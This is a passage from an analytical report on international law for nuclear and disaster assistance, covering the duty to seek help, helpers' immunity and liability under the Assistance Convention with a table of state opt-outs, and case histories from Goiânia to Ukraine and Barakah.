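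The Commission chose a duty to "seek" help because it thought that if a state had to "request" help, another state's acceptance might seem enough to let its helpers in. Seeking help means starting a negotiation, and the affected state can still choose among helpers. The Commission also accepts that the affected state is normally in the best position to judge its own capacity, as long as it does so in good faith.

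Draft article 13 requires the affected state's consent for foreign assistance, but the state must not withhold consent arbitrarily, and it should answer offers in good time whenever possible. Potential helpers have much lighter duties under draft article 12. They may offer assistance, and they must consider any specific request and reply quickly, but they don't have to send anything. This is close to Article 2(3) of the Assistance Convention. An affected state could therefore breach the rules by failing to seek help, while other states could comply with them and still refuse its requests.

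Under the draft articles, a state that arbitrarily refused help would be breaking international law, but helpers would still need its consent to enter. In practice, the government would have to justify its refusal to other states at the time, or perhaps to a court later. This is a modest change, but it would give diplomats a legal argument as well as an appeal to sympathy.

### What governments object to

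Several governments oppose even the duty to seek help in draft article 11. China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would change the wording so that a state "may" seek help, as in the Assistance Convention. Brazil's *Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2025) would delete the article.

One disagreement is about who decides that a state can't cope. China wants the text to leave this to the affected state's discretion. It cites Malaysia, South Africa and Cuba as taking a similar position, and notes that South Korea asked what practical standard would show that a disaster had "manifestly" exceeded a state's capacity. The Commission already lets the affected state make the first assessment, so the remaining dispute is whether anyone else may later say that this assessment was not honest.

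The word "arbitrarily" has been more contentious. China would delete the rule against arbitrary refusal, arguing that the Commission never explained how to tell when a refusal is arbitrary and that states could abuse the rule to interfere in others' affairs. According to China's survey of earlier comments, Israel, Argentina and India asked for a clearer meaning, Malaysia and Ireland wanted to know who would decide, and Iran feared that politics would influence the decision. Russia thought the article should express a moral and political duty instead of a legal one.

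A government might refuse a military transport plane because it distrusts the country that sent it, or a medical team because its own hospitals still have room. Outsiders could find it very hard to tell a good reason from a pretext, especially in the first days. But refusals should not all be treated alike, and a refusal is fairly easy to judge when the government gives no reason while people die.

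China and Brazil also deny that the duty to seek help is part of existing law. China says the duty lacks support in what states generally do and in what they believe the law requires, the two things that normally establish a customary rule. The Commission says in its commentary that the draft articles contain both existing law and proposals for developing it, which is a more careful position than its critics sometimes suggest. A treaty containing the duty would bind the states that join it, whether or not the duty was law before.

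Brazil's deeper worry is that a duty to seek help implies a right to give it, and therefore an obligation to accept it. Under the draft, consent remains necessary, and the Commission says that an offer creates no obligation to accept. But Brazil has a point that the rule on arbitrary refusal somewhat limits a state's freedom to say no. Brazil would replace the rule with a requirement that a state give "due consideration" to its duty to protect people when it decides on an offer. This would still link refusal to the protection of the population, but a government that refused help would probably always claim to have given the matter due consideration.

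The United Kingdom would make the rule stricter by keeping draft article 11 as it is and adding that failure to answer an offer in good time may count as an arbitrary refusal. This is one of the few attempts to specify what "arbitrary" means, and a delay is much easier to prove than a bad motive. According to China's survey, the United Kingdom itself once pointed out how difficult it would be to tell whether a refusal was arbitrary.

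It can also be unclear which government must consent. The draft defines an affected state as one with the disaster on its territory, or on territory under its jurisdiction or control. China objects that this could produce two affected states in occupied or disputed land, and asks whether helpers would need permission from both. It proposes deleting the reference to jurisdiction and control. That would simplify the text, but people living under an occupying power might then depend on consent from a government that couldn't let anyone in. The Assistance Convention doesn't settle the question either, since Article 3(a) refers to the requesting state's "territory" without elaborating.

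### Can a state in crisis really direct the help?

The British proposals also challenge the second kind of control. They would replace "direction, control, coordination and supervision" in draft article 10 with a reference to the state's role in initiating, organising, coordinating and implementing relief. The new wording comes from General Assembly resolution 46/182, which sets out the UN's principles for humanitarian assistance. The United Kingdom argues that control and supervision may be impractical when many helpers are at work or when the disaster has stopped the state's own institutions from functioning.

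The argument has less force against the nuclear rule, even though Article 3(a) uses the same four terms. An earthquake can bring hundreds of organisations into a country within days, many of them private charities that no ministry invited. A nuclear assistance mission is much smaller, with named members and a signed plan, so one official can reasonably keep track of it. A government that has stopped functioning is a harder problem, because Article 3 lets it agree to hand over direction but someone must still be able to give that agreement.

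The United Kingdom accepts the stronger wording in one field, telecommunications. The Tampere Convention, a 1998 treaty on telecommunications in disasters, preserves a state's right to direct, control, coordinate and supervise foreign help with its networks. In its paper, the United Kingdom considers this justified because states regulate telecommunications closely and have valid national security reasons for doing so. Similar reasons could apply to foreign experts working on a country's computers.

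### Where the treaty talks stand

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided that states should turn the Commission's draft into a binding treaty by the end of 2027. According to the United Nations' *Protection of persons in the event of disasters*, a summary of the work of the Assembly's legal committee, delegations stressed in October 2025 that foreign help should require the affected state's consent. One view was that the treaty should also consider help without consent. Some delegations thought the draft balanced the interests of affected and assisting states well enough, while others thought it needed work.

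The same committee met again from 6 to 10 April 2026 to prepare a single negotiating text. It did not settle the disagreements, so the competing versions of the duty to seek help are still open. It asked the UN's staff to finish a text that combines the Commission's articles with governments' proposals, including any that arrived by 15 May. The United Nations (2026) announced that a preparatory committee would meet in New York from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to pass the text on and discuss how the conference would work.

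The conference is to take place in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if the delegates need them. Until states adopt a treaty and enough of them join it, the draft articles do not bind anyone. A government can still deny that it has a duty to seek help, and the main reply remains the Commission's human rights argument.

A new treaty could affect nuclear emergencies without amending the Assistance Convention. Article 12 allows later agreements that fit the Convention's object and purpose, and a duty to seek help after a disaster probably would. A state that had joined both treaties might then have to seek help after a very large reactor accident, even though the Convention alone would only allow it to. If negotiators in Manila adopt China's wording, that state will remain free not to ask for help, as it has been since 1987.

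## What legal protection do the helpers have?

Articles 8 and 10 of the Assistance Convention give the helpers legal protection. Article 8 limits what the host country's police, courts and tax authorities can do to them, and Article 10 settles who pays for any damage. This protection matters because a team leader who refuses an unsafe order may be breaking the host's emergency law, and a team that follows every order can still spread contamination through someone's house or miss a fragment of caesium that a child later picks up. Both articles are generous to the helpers, but the Convention lets each state reject most of their content when it joins, and almost a third of the states have rejected or restricted some of it.

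### Police, courts and taxes

Article 8(1), in the Centre for International Law's copy, places a general duty on the requesting state to give the helpers the privileges, immunities and facilities "necessary" for their work. The article doesn't define "necessary" or specify who decides what is necessary.

Article 8(2) gives the helpers immunity from arrest and detention, and from the host's criminal, civil and administrative courts. They need this because ordinary emergency work can look like an offence. A team may have to enter private buildings, remove property or, in an AI emergency, break into computers.

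The immunity covers only what helpers do, or fail to do, in performing their duties. A technician who hits a parked car while surveying a street for radiation is probably immune, but she probably isn't if she hits it on her way back from a restaurant. Diplomats have much broader protection, since a host country generally can't arrest them even for what they do off duty.

Helpers also get this immunity only if their government has notified the host about them and the host has accepted them. A replacement driver who joins on the last morning, before anyone has told the host, would not have it. An easy way to avoid this problem is to list every team member in the assistance action plan, as the worked example in the RANET manual does.

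The Convention doesn't say who decides whether an act was part of someone's duties. A local judge would probably have to decide, so a helper with a good claim to immunity might still need a lawyer to establish it. The immunity applies only in the host country's courts, so the helper's own country can still prosecute, and an injured person could try to sue there.

The helpers are exempt from taxes and duties connected with their work, but not from those included in ordinary prices, such as value-added tax. That example comes from a 1989 commentary on the Convention by the lawyer Berthold Moser, available in a collection from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019).

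Under Article 8(3), the host can't tax, seize or requisition the team's equipment, and a local court can't "attach" it, which means freezing it as security for a debt. For example, the host's army can't take the team's helicopter without permission, and a hotel that the team owes money can't have the radiation detectors impounded. Moser writes that officials may not search the equipment either, but the article doesn't mention searches, so customs officers could perhaps still open the boxes.

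The article also requires the host to make it easier for the team to enter, stay and leave. If asked, the host must arrange to decontaminate the equipment, as far as it can, before returning it.

Under Article 8(6), the host doesn't have to give any of this protection to its own nationals or permanent residents. A Brazilian doctor who works in Germany and flies to Brazil with a German team might therefore be the only member a Brazilian court could try.

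Article 8(7) still requires everyone with these privileges to respect local law. Immunity stops the courts from acting against a helper who breaks that law, but the conduct is still unlawful. A host that can't prosecute a reckless helper can still complain to the helper's government or end the mission.

### Who pays for the damage

Article 10 applies unless the two sides agree otherwise. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or the environment that occur in the host's territory, or in another area under its control, in the course of the assistance. Under Article 10(2), the requesting state must:

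- bring no legal proceedings against the assisting party or anyone acting for it;
- deal with any claims that third parties bring against them;
- hold them harmless, meaning that it bears the cost of those claims;
- compensate them if team members are hurt or killed, or if they lose equipment other than consumables.

Suppose a foreign team is removing a caesium source from a town and drops the container outside a bakery. The host can't sue the team for the cost of the clean-up. If the baker sues, the host must take over the case and pay any award. This seems to apply even if the baker sues in the team's home country, because Article 10 depends on where the damage happened and has no condition about which court hears the claim. If the accident also burns one of the team's technicians and ruins its robot, the host owes compensation for both.

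These duties don't apply if individuals caused the harm through "willful misconduct", which Moser takes to mean intentional damage. On that reading, the host pays even for very serious carelessness.

This is hard on a poor country, which could have to pay for a rich country's blunder in the middle of a disaster. Otherwise, though, people who came at the host's request, perhaps for free, would risk a lawsuit over every mistake they made while working quickly in a dangerous place. The host can at least decide whether to invite them, and it directs their work. The drafters' choice seems reasonable, but it puts a heavy burden on the host government, which can't know in advance how much it will owe because the article sets no limit.

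The injured are less well protected than the helpers. According to Moser, the host must either reach an arrangement with the claimants or keep the helpers free of the claim. The article doesn't set how much claimants should get, or when, so both depend on the host's own law.

Article 10(2) also doesn't require the host to pay claims for damage outside its own territory. If water from a decontamination job carried caesium into a neighbouring country, for example, farmers there could sue the foreign team.

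After a reactor accident, the plant's operator would be a more obvious target for compensation claims than a foreign team. Article 10(3) allows compensation under other treaties, and the nuclear liability conventions put the main burden on the operator. According to another paper in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency collection, the minimum liability is €700 million under the revised Paris Convention and 300 million Special Drawing Rights, then about €355 million, under the revised Vienna Convention. Those treaties generally don't cover a radioactive source stolen from a hospital, so Article 10 probably matters more for small emergencies than for very large ones.

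The two articles also protect different parties. Article 8 gives individuals immunity from legal process. Article 10 extends to the assisting state and any "legal entities" acting for it, which would include private companies. If a firm lends its government two engineers and a robot, the engineers have immunity in the host's courts and the firm doesn't, but the host must still pay claims against the firm.

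Under Article 10(4), the host doesn't have to apply these rules "to its nationals or permanent residents". This could mean people who bring claims or local people working for the foreign team. The first reading would remove most of the protection, since nearly everyone a foreign team might injure will be a local resident. The second is more likely, because Article 8(6) makes the same exception for them. Moser repeats the sentence without choosing between these readings.

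### How many states have opted out

Articles 8(9) and 10(5) let a state declare that it rejects Article 8(2) and (3), or Article 10(2), "in whole or in part". It can also accept Article 10(2) except in cases of gross negligence. The Convention doesn't define gross negligence, but the term usually means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A state can make these declarations only when it signs or joins, so it can't take away its helpers' protection in the middle of a crisis. It can withdraw a declaration at any time, which would add protection.

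The Dutch Treaty Database contains the text of every declaration. In September 2026, 127 states were parties, and the declarations on these two articles were as follows.

| Provision | Position | Number | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(2) and (3) | Full opt-out | 20 | Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Bolivia, Canada, France, India, Iran, Ireland, Monaco, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Syria, Thailand |
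| Article 8(2) and (3) | Partial or conditional opt-out | 11 | Denmark, Eritrea, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
| Article 8 | Applies subject to national law | 2 | Egypt, Sri Lanka |
| Article 10(2) | Full opt-out | 24 | Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Cambodia, Canada, Colombia, El Salvador, France, India, Iran, Ireland, Israel, Monaco, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Sri Lanka, Syria, Thailand, Türkiye |
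| Article 10(2) | Excludes gross negligence | 7 | Austria, China, Denmark, Finland, Iraq, Italy, Pakistan |
| Article 10(2) | Other conditions | 2 | Sweden, United States |

Forty states have limited one or both articles, and 18 of them reject both sets of paragraphs in full. The other 87 states have accepted both articles in full. They include Germany and Brazil, as well as Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, which opted out only of the Convention's procedure for settling disputes.

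A few of these classifications are debatable. Iraq's declaration names Article 8 but relies on the power in Article 10(5) to exclude gross negligence, so it is listed under Article 10. Ireland's opt-outs appear in the IAEA's compilation of declarations up to 1996 only as statements made on signing, five years before Ireland ratified. They probably still count, because the Convention expressly allows states to make them when signing. The Netherlands isn't in the table because it excluded Article 10(2) only while applying the Convention provisionally, before it ratified.

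The partial opt-outs vary a lot. New Zealand rejects the immunity from arrest and legal process and the protection of equipment from seizure, but accepts the tax exemptions. Norway and Türkiye accept immunity from criminal proceedings but not from civil ones, and reject the tax exemption for personnel. Israel rejects only the immunity from arrest and legal process. Japan rejects only the exemption from certain taxes, including income tax. Eritrea wants to keep its courts' jurisdiction over traffic violations and claims over accidents involving a helper's car. Sweden's declaration on Article 8 excludes only Swedish citizens and residents, which Article 8(6) already allows.

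Opting out has become less common. Of the 69 states that had joined by the end of 1996, 28 had limited Article 8 or Article 10, compared with only 12 of the roughly 58 that have joined since. The Dutch Treaty Database's change log records no declarations from the four newest parties, Turkmenistan, Liberia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. States with little nuclear expertise may care more about attracting help than about keeping their courts open to claims against helpers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Cambodia and Myanmar both opted out in 2022.

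States that have opted out also tend to stay out. Every declaration on these two articles that the IAEA listed in 1996 is still in the Dutch database. Governments do sometimes reconsider, though. By 1996, Bulgaria, Hungary and Mongolia had withdrawn their objections to the dispute procedure.

### One pair of states

Canada rejects Article 8(2) and (3) and Article 10(2), but Germany has accepted all three. Suppose Canada asks Germany for help finding a radioactive source at a port, and a German technician accidentally contaminates a warehouse.

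If Germany were the host and a Brazilian technician had made the mistake, she would be immune from the German courts and Germany would handle the warehouse owner's claim. In Canada, the Convention's specific protections don't apply. The police could investigate the German technician, and the owner could sue her or the German government. Canada wouldn't have to take over the claim and could bring one of its own. If the technician were injured or her equipment ruined, Canada wouldn't owe compensation under Article 10. Germany and the technician might have other defences outside these paragraphs, such as the ordinary rules on suing a foreign state.

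Opting out of only one article has different results. Australia rejects Article 8(2) and (3) but accepts Article 10(2). The warehouse owner in Sydney could therefore sue the technician, and the Australian government would have to handle the case and pay. This may be better than the Convention's own arrangement, because the owner can go to court and the technician doesn't have to pay, though the technician could still face prosecution.

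China has done roughly the reverse. It accepts Article 8 in full, so its courts can't try the technician for what she did on duty. It also pays for ordinary mistakes under Article 10. If it considered her grossly negligent, it could refuse to cover the claims and could pursue the German government.

An exclusion for gross negligence may weaken the protection more than it first appears. Anyone who sues has an incentive to call a mistake gross, and the helpers may not know whether they are protected until a court decides, perhaps years later. The court would also have to judge decisions made in a hurry, in protective suits and with poor information.

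### Does an opt-out also count against the state that made it?

Suppose the accident happens in Germany and Canada sends the team. Germany has made no declaration about either article, so on the Convention's wording alone it would owe the Canadians full protection, although Canada wouldn't give a German team the same.

The general law of treaties supports the opposite conclusion. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation changes the treaty for the state that makes it and, "to the same extent", for any other party in its dealings with that state. A reservation is any statement by which a joining state excludes or alters the legal effect of a provision for itself, whatever it calls the statement. Canada's declarations seem to fit that description, so Germany would not have to give the Canadian team the protections that Canada has rejected. Article 21 leaves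 the treaty unchanged between other parties, so Germany and Brazil would still owe each other everything in Articles 8 and 10.

France and India never joined the Vienna Convention, but states generally treat these rules as customary law, which binds them anyway.

One could argue against this from the wording of the Assistance Convention. Article 13(3) lets states opt out of the dispute procedure and expressly frees the other parties from that procedure in their dealings with a state that opts out. The opt-outs in Articles 8(9) and 10(5) have no such sentence, so the drafters may have meant them to release only the state that opts out.

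This argument is fairly weak. Moser notes that the dispute procedure follows the pattern of other international agreements, so the drafters, who were working in a hurry, may have copied the extra sentence along with the rest of the clause. It would also be odd if they had given states that refuse to protect foreign helpers a right to full protection for their own helpers without saying so.

Two governments have set their own terms for reciprocity instead of relying on general law. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the United States declared that it would match any other party's opt-out from either article. The United Kingdom undertook to apply Article 8(2) and (3) to another state's helpers only as far as that state is bound towards the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom also grants a tax exemption only if the help is free, and then only for income tax on the helpers' pay. The United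 States has declared that it charges for its assistance unless it says otherwise, so American experts on a mission to Britain would have no tax exemption under the Convention unless the United States waived its charges.

If opt-outs do work in both directions, they mostly hurt states that are more likely to give help than to need it. France has a large nuclear industry and many specialists it could send abroad. It has kept its courts open to claims against foreign helpers, so its own experts have probably lost protection in countries that would otherwise have granted it.

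When several countries help at once, their teams can also have different legal protection, even if they work in the same contaminated street under the same joint command. If Germany were the host, a Brazilian team would have full protection, while a French team would have lost most of it. A Chinese team would have Article 8 immunity, but Germany could refuse to cover its gross negligence.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

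A state can't use Article 8(9) to reject Article 8(1), so even Canada and France must give foreign helpers the privileges and immunities that their work requires. It is unclear which ones those are. Immunity from arrest seems necessary, because a team could hardly search for a source while its leader was in jail for entering a building as the action plan required. Immunity from a civil claim two years later is much less clearly necessary, because the work is over by then. Article 8(1) also doesn't specify who pays.

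In its declaration, Italy interprets Article 8(1) as covering only the privileges and immunities in the paragraphs that follow it. This makes little difference in Italy, which accepts most of those paragraphs. But if a state that had rejected Article 8(2) and (3) took the same view, Article 8(1) would guarantee almost nothing. A broader reading is more convincing, because otherwise the drafters had little reason to bar states from opting out of Article 8(1).

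Syria has gone further and entered a reservation to Article 8(1) itself. The Convention neither provides for such a reservation nor expressly forbids one, and the database shows no objection from another party. Egypt and Sri Lanka have made all of Article 8 subject to their national law, which could have a similar effect if that law gives helpers no special status.

A host government that has opted out also keeps several smaller duties. It must protect the team and its equipment under Article 3, help the team enter and leave, and ensure that the equipment is returned. It might therefore be able to impound a detector for a while, but not to keep it. If the host won't let a team member board a plane, the team's government can cite the duty to help people leave.

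Article 8(8) preserves any protection that helpers may have from other sources. One such source is the IAEA's own agreement on privileges and immunities, approved in 1959, which the United Kingdom's declaration refers to for help that the agency provides. An expert who travels for the IAEA may therefore be better protected legally than one doing the same job for a national team, at least if the host country has joined that agreement.

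For everyone else, the best remedy is probably the assistance action plan. The Convention doesn't oblige a host that has opted out to protect the team, but the host can still agree to do so for one mission, and a worried helper can make this a condition of its offer. Promises about money should be fairly simple to write down. Immunity from the courts may be harder to grant, because the nuclear regulator who signs the plan may have no power under national law to stop a judge from hearing a citizen's case. A host could also withdraw its opt-out by notifying the IAEA, but it might still need to change its law before its courts would respect the immunity.

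### Why governments objected

States almost never give reasons in their declarations. Most declarations are one sentence long and only list the paragraphs that the state rejects. Some states add conditions, which hint at their reasons.

One concern is access to local courts and local law. Saudi Arabia says it will apply local law to claims, and Algeria said on signing that national law would govern legal proceedings and compensation. The declarations by Norway and Türkiye also fit this concern because they keep civil claims open, as does Eritrea's for car accidents. A government may find it difficult to tell citizens injured by a foreigner on official business that they can't sue. Some countries' constitutions may not allow the government to block such lawsuits.

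Some states also limit the protection so that people who behave very badly answer for it. Iraq says it excludes gross negligence so that the assisting party "will not be exempt from responsibility". Denmark withholds immunity under Article 8 in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The treaty itself has a gap because its exception for wilful misconduct appears only in Article 10. A helper who deliberately caused harm might still claim immunity under Article 8, although a court could find that sabotage was not part of the helper's duties.

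Sweden's solution is perhaps the most careful. It agrees to pay but reserves the right to recover the money afterwards, only from a helper who caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. The injured person then doesn't have to wait while two governments argue about how serious the mistake was.

Several of the partial opt-outs are about tax. Japan wants to rely on its existing double-taxation treaties, and Italy insists that no exemption applies to value-added tax. These objections are unlikely to stop helpers from coming.

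Some states may well have opted out of Article 10 entirely because of the potential cost, although none gives this reason in its declaration. A government that accepts Article 10(2) takes on unlimited liability for the mistakes of helpers it doesn't yet know.

### Have helpers been sued, detained or put off?

It is unclear whether anyone has ever sued or arrested a member of a nuclear assistance team over their work. Moser names no case, but he was writing when the Convention had been in force for only about two years. At least nine states had already joined with limits on Article 8 or Article 10, but he explains what the articles require without discussing the opt-outs from them. He comments on the use of opt-outs only for the dispute procedure.

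The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the risk is small. Missions are usually short and involve few people, and the host has good reason to treat the helpers well. But because of RANET's secrecy rules, a government could settle a claim without the public hearing of it. Radiation injuries can also take years to appear, and by then they may be hard to link to something a foreign team did or missed.

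It is unclear how many governments have declined to send a team because they feared liability. States don't have to explain a refusal, so they would seldom reveal this motive. Dozens of countries have registered in RANET despite the opt-outs, which suggests that the legal risk doesn't deter every government. But foreign ministry lawyers may not look closely at the host's declarations until a real request arrives.

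## How often have the arrangements been used, and what did they achieve?

States seem to have used the nuclear assistance arrangements fairly rarely, and mostly for accidents that injured a small number of people. The main exception is Ukraine, which has received help continuously since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. A precise total is hard to give because the IAEA has counted different things in different years, and requests sent directly from one government to another may not appear in its figures.

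### What counts as use

A government can use the arrangements in several ways:

- It can make a request under the Assistance Convention, which strictly speaking only a party can do.
- It can ask the IAEA for emergency help without being a party.
- It can receive a field mission, in which experts travel to the country.
- It can receive equipment, such as radiation detectors, with or without anyone to operate it.
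- It can invite experts to review a plant, a regulator or the handling of an accident, usually when nothing urgent is left to do.

The totals for requests, missions, deliveries and reviews need not match. A single request for a medical team and twenty detectors would add both a mission and a delivery to the figures. A state can also receive useful help without a mission, as when a specialist abroad answers its questions by telephone. Many reviews have nothing to do with an emergency.

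### The yearly figures

According to its annual report, the IAEA took "response actions" in 34 events in 2012 and offered its "good offices" in 17. At the request of states, it coordinated three field missions through RANET. The teams worked out how much radiation people had received, gave medical advice and helped recover a radioactive source.

When the agency offers its good offices, it is offering to help or to arrange help, and the state is free to ignore the offer. Eleven of the 17 events were earthquakes and tsunamis. After a large earthquake, the agency can contact a government before anyone knows whether a reactor or a radiation source in a hospital is damaged, and in most cases a radiation team probably has nothing to do. So the fact that there were 17 offers and only three missions doesn't show that 14 governments turned down help they needed.

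In 2015 the IAEA learned of 264 events that involved or were suspected of involving radiation. It took action in 29 of them and offered its good offices six times, including for lost radioactive sources and after earthquakes. It is unclear how many of the 29 led to a mission, because a response action could be anything from a few telephone calls to sending a team.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) lists 178 events in 2024 that the agency learned of from national authorities, earthquake alerts or the media. That is a third fewer than in 2015, but radiation accidents have not necessarily become less common. Fewer earthquakes, or less monitoring of the news by agency staff, could also lower the total.

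The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) gives a much smaller number, 35 events that states reported through the agency's protected emergency website in the twelve months to June 2025. This count excludes events the agency learned of only from alerts and news reports, so it can't be used to extend the earlier series.

| Measure | 2012 | 2015 | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
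| Events the IAEA learned of from any source | | 264 | 178 | |
| Events that states reported on the emergency website | | | | 35 |
| Events in which the IAEA took action | 34 | 29 | | |
| Offers of good offices | 17 | 6 | | |
| Field missions after a request | 3 | | | |

Blanks in the table are missing figures, not zeros. Only 2012 has a figure for field missions, which isn't enough for an average. If the agency counts every mission as a response action, it sent missions to at most 29 events in 2015, and probably far fewer.

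Invited reviews are far more common than emergency missions. The IAEA carried out 55 peer review and advisory services in 2023 and 46 in 2024. They assess, for example, how well a regulator works or whether an old reactor can run for longer, and three of those in 2024 examined designs for small reactors. Counting these reviews together with emergency missions would make the assistance system look much more heavily used than it is.

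Supplies of equipment are harder to count, but they seem to have become more important. The IAEA says that it and several states are revising the RANET manual, including its templates for assistance action plans, "in view of recent requests for equipment". The manual's example plan is mostly about people, but a shipment of detectors raises other questions, such as who will repair them and whether the host has to return them.

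RANET grew from 28 member countries at the end of 2015 to 43 at the end of 2024, an increase of about half. There is no similar rise in the figures for missions, but they are too incomplete to rule one out.

### Four accidents with small numbers of victims

The best-known accidents show what foreign help can do more clearly than the totals do. The Convention was not always the legal basis for that help.

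In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium-137 source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, and someone broke it open. The powder inside glowed in the dark, and people shared it with relatives and neighbours for about two weeks before anyone recognised it as radioactive. Four people died, and tests found contamination on or in about 250. Doctors and radiation specialists from several countries came to help, some through the IAEA, but Brazilians did most of the treatment and cleanup.

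The Convention had been in force for seven months, but Brazil was not yet a party. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Brazil signed in September 1986 but ratified only in December 1990. A few other signatories had declared that they would apply the Convention provisionally, but the database shows no such declaration by Brazil. Brazil therefore received help even though no state had a treaty duty to answer it promptly and the foreign specialists couldn't rely on the Convention's immunities.

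**Panama, 2000–01.** Staff at Panama's national cancer hospital changed how they entered data about shielding blocks into the radiotherapy planning computer. The computer calculated treatment times that were much too long, and 28 patients received overdoses over several months. Panama asked the IAEA for help in May 2001, and a team of doctors and physicists arrived within days. Eight of the patients had already died, and the team concluded that radiation had probably caused five of those deaths.

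Panama had been a party since May 1999, so it could request help under the Convention. The assistance was closer to an accident investigation than a rescue, because the overdoses had already stopped. The experts could still establish the cause, advise on care for the survivors and help the IAEA warn other hospitals that they could make the same mistake.

**Lia, Georgia, 2001–02.** In December 2001, three men collecting firewood near the village of Lia found two hot metal objects in the snow and used them to keep warm overnight. The objects were strontium-90 sources from abandoned Soviet generators that made electricity from the heat of radioactive decay. All three fell ill. Georgia asked the IAEA for help in early January, and at the beginning of February a Georgian team recovered both sources with the agency's advice. Team members took very short turns near the sources to limit each person's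 dose. Hospitals in France and Russia treated the two most badly injured men, one of whom died in 2004.

Georgia joined the Convention only in April 2018, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, more than sixteen years after the accident. But it was a member of the IAEA, so it could ask for help under Article 2(6). The help clearly achieved something, because it removed two extremely dangerous objects from a forest where other villagers might have found them. It came too late to prevent the men's injuries.

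In 2005, a worker at a construction site in Nueva Aldea, Chile, picked up an iridium-192 source that had fallen out of a device for inspecting welds. Not knowing what it was, he put it in his trouser pocket, where it burned him severely. Chile asked the IAEA for help, and about two weeks after the accident the man was in a specialised military hospital near Paris. Surgeons there used estimates of the radiation dose to different parts of his body to decide how much tissue to remove. They also gave him a new treatment with his own stem cells, and he survived.

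Chile had ratified in September 2004, so it was already a party when the accident happened. The same French hospital had also treated one of the men from Lia, which suggests that few places have this experience.

Brazil, Chile, Georgia and Panama are not among the 35 RANET members listed in the IAEA's *Assistance Regardless of Distance*, which dates from February 2020. Brazil's absence is the most surprising, because it runs nuclear power plants and learned a great deal from the Goiânia accident.

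### Japan in 2011

The Fukushima accident was the largest nuclear emergency since the Convention took effect. Japan didn't invoke the Convention, but it still received foreign help. The United States, which had forces based in the country, sent aircraft to map the radiation and supplied barges of fresh water for cooling the reactors. Other governments and companies offered equipment and advice.

The IAEA's director general at the time, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week, and the agency sent small teams to measure radiation. In late May an international fact-finding mission visited the damaged plant with the government's agreement. Its main purpose was to learn lessons for nuclear safety, so it was more a review than emergency help.

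Japan had good reasons to arrange help directly with other countries rather than through RANET. It had many nuclear specialists of its own, and its closest ally could send people who already knew how to work with Japanese officials. RANET also had little to offer the damaged plant's operators at the time. It is less clear what Japan could have gained from the network, though it might have made it easier to combine measurements from several countries or sort through the many offers of help.

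The network gained more from the accident than it contributed to Japan's response. The accident prompted the 2013 additions to RANET, and teams have since used the evacuated zone around the plant for realistic practice in measuring radiation. In October 2024 the IAEA was still holding monitoring workshops in Miharu, a town in Fukushima prefecture.

### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine, the largest known user of international nuclear help, has been a party to the Convention since it took effect. It has also registered capabilities in RANET, so it could help other countries.

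The help it receives is much broader than the missions in the RANET manual. IAEA staff were already at the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant when, in January 2023, the agency stationed people at four more sites: the Khmelnytskyy, Rivne and South Ukraine power plants and Chernobyl. They stayed at all five throughout 2024 without a break. According to the IAEA, the programme also includes:

- equipment for nuclear safety and security;
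- medical help for the people who run the plants;
- help with keeping radioactive sources safe and secure;
- help with the effects of the destruction of the Kakhovka dam.

In 2024 the agency extended its work to the stability of Ukraine's energy infrastructure, because frequent damage to the grid had made the supply of electricity to nuclear plants unreliable. A reactor needs outside electricity to run its cooling pumps even when shut down.

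Much of the work in Ukraine aims to prevent a nuclear accident, while the Convention was written mainly to deal with one. The distinction matters little in practice, but it affects any count of how often the arrangements have been used. A mission under the manual has a named team, a list of tasks and an end date. The presence in Ukraine has lasted for years and would count as one case in any tally of emergencies, though it has probably taken more staff time than many ordinary missions combined.

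The results are mixed. The Khmelnytskyy, Rivne and South Ukraine plants continued to operate safely in 2023 and 2024, despite nearby drones and frequent air raid alarms. Conditions at Zaporizhzhya did not improve. The IAEA judges each plant against seven "indispensable pillars" of safety in wartime, such as the physical integrity of the reactors and a secure power supply. It reported that the war had fully or partly compromised six of the seven at Zaporizhzhya in 2023 and had compromised all seven in 2024. The plant came under direct attack on 7 April 2024.

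It would be unfair to blame the helpers for this, since technicians cannot prevent drone attacks. It is hard to say how much worse things would have been without them. The clearest benefit is probably that other governments did not have to rely for information on what Russia and Ukraine said about the plant, as the two often blamed each other. In the year to June 2025, the agency's emergency website carried more than 220 posts about the situation in Ukraine.

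Zaporizhzhya also shows a weakness in arrangements that depend on a government's invitation. Ukraine can invite the IAEA to its own plant, but Russian troops and military equipment are on the site. A team therefore needs Russia's practical cooperation to get in, move around and leave. The Convention does not set out how to obtain this cooperation, and the agency had to negotiate it during the war.

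### Barakah: a visit after the event

On 17 May 2026 a drone struck the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. Rafael Grossi told the IAEA's Board of Governors on 8 June that the explosion had damaged an electrical installation and that the plant had needed its backup diesel generators (IAEA, 2026). Radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt.

Grossi visited Barakah about two weeks after the strike and spoke to the workers who had been on shift. He told the Board that they had responded "effectively and professionally", as the IAEA had trained them to do. He mentioned no request from the Emirates for emergency assistance.

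The visit may well have been useful, since a state that invites the agency in after an incident can learn what went wrong, and neighbours may find an outsider's account more reassuring than the operator's. But plant staff had dealt with the loss of power long before Grossi arrived. A review can only help with the next incident, whereas emergency assistance has to change what happens while there is still something to find, treat or contain.

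The agency also had safety and security experts on standby to travel to the region if an accident happened, but this would become assistance only if a government asked for them. Barakah would therefore appear in the yearly figures as an event and perhaps as a response action, but not as a field mission.

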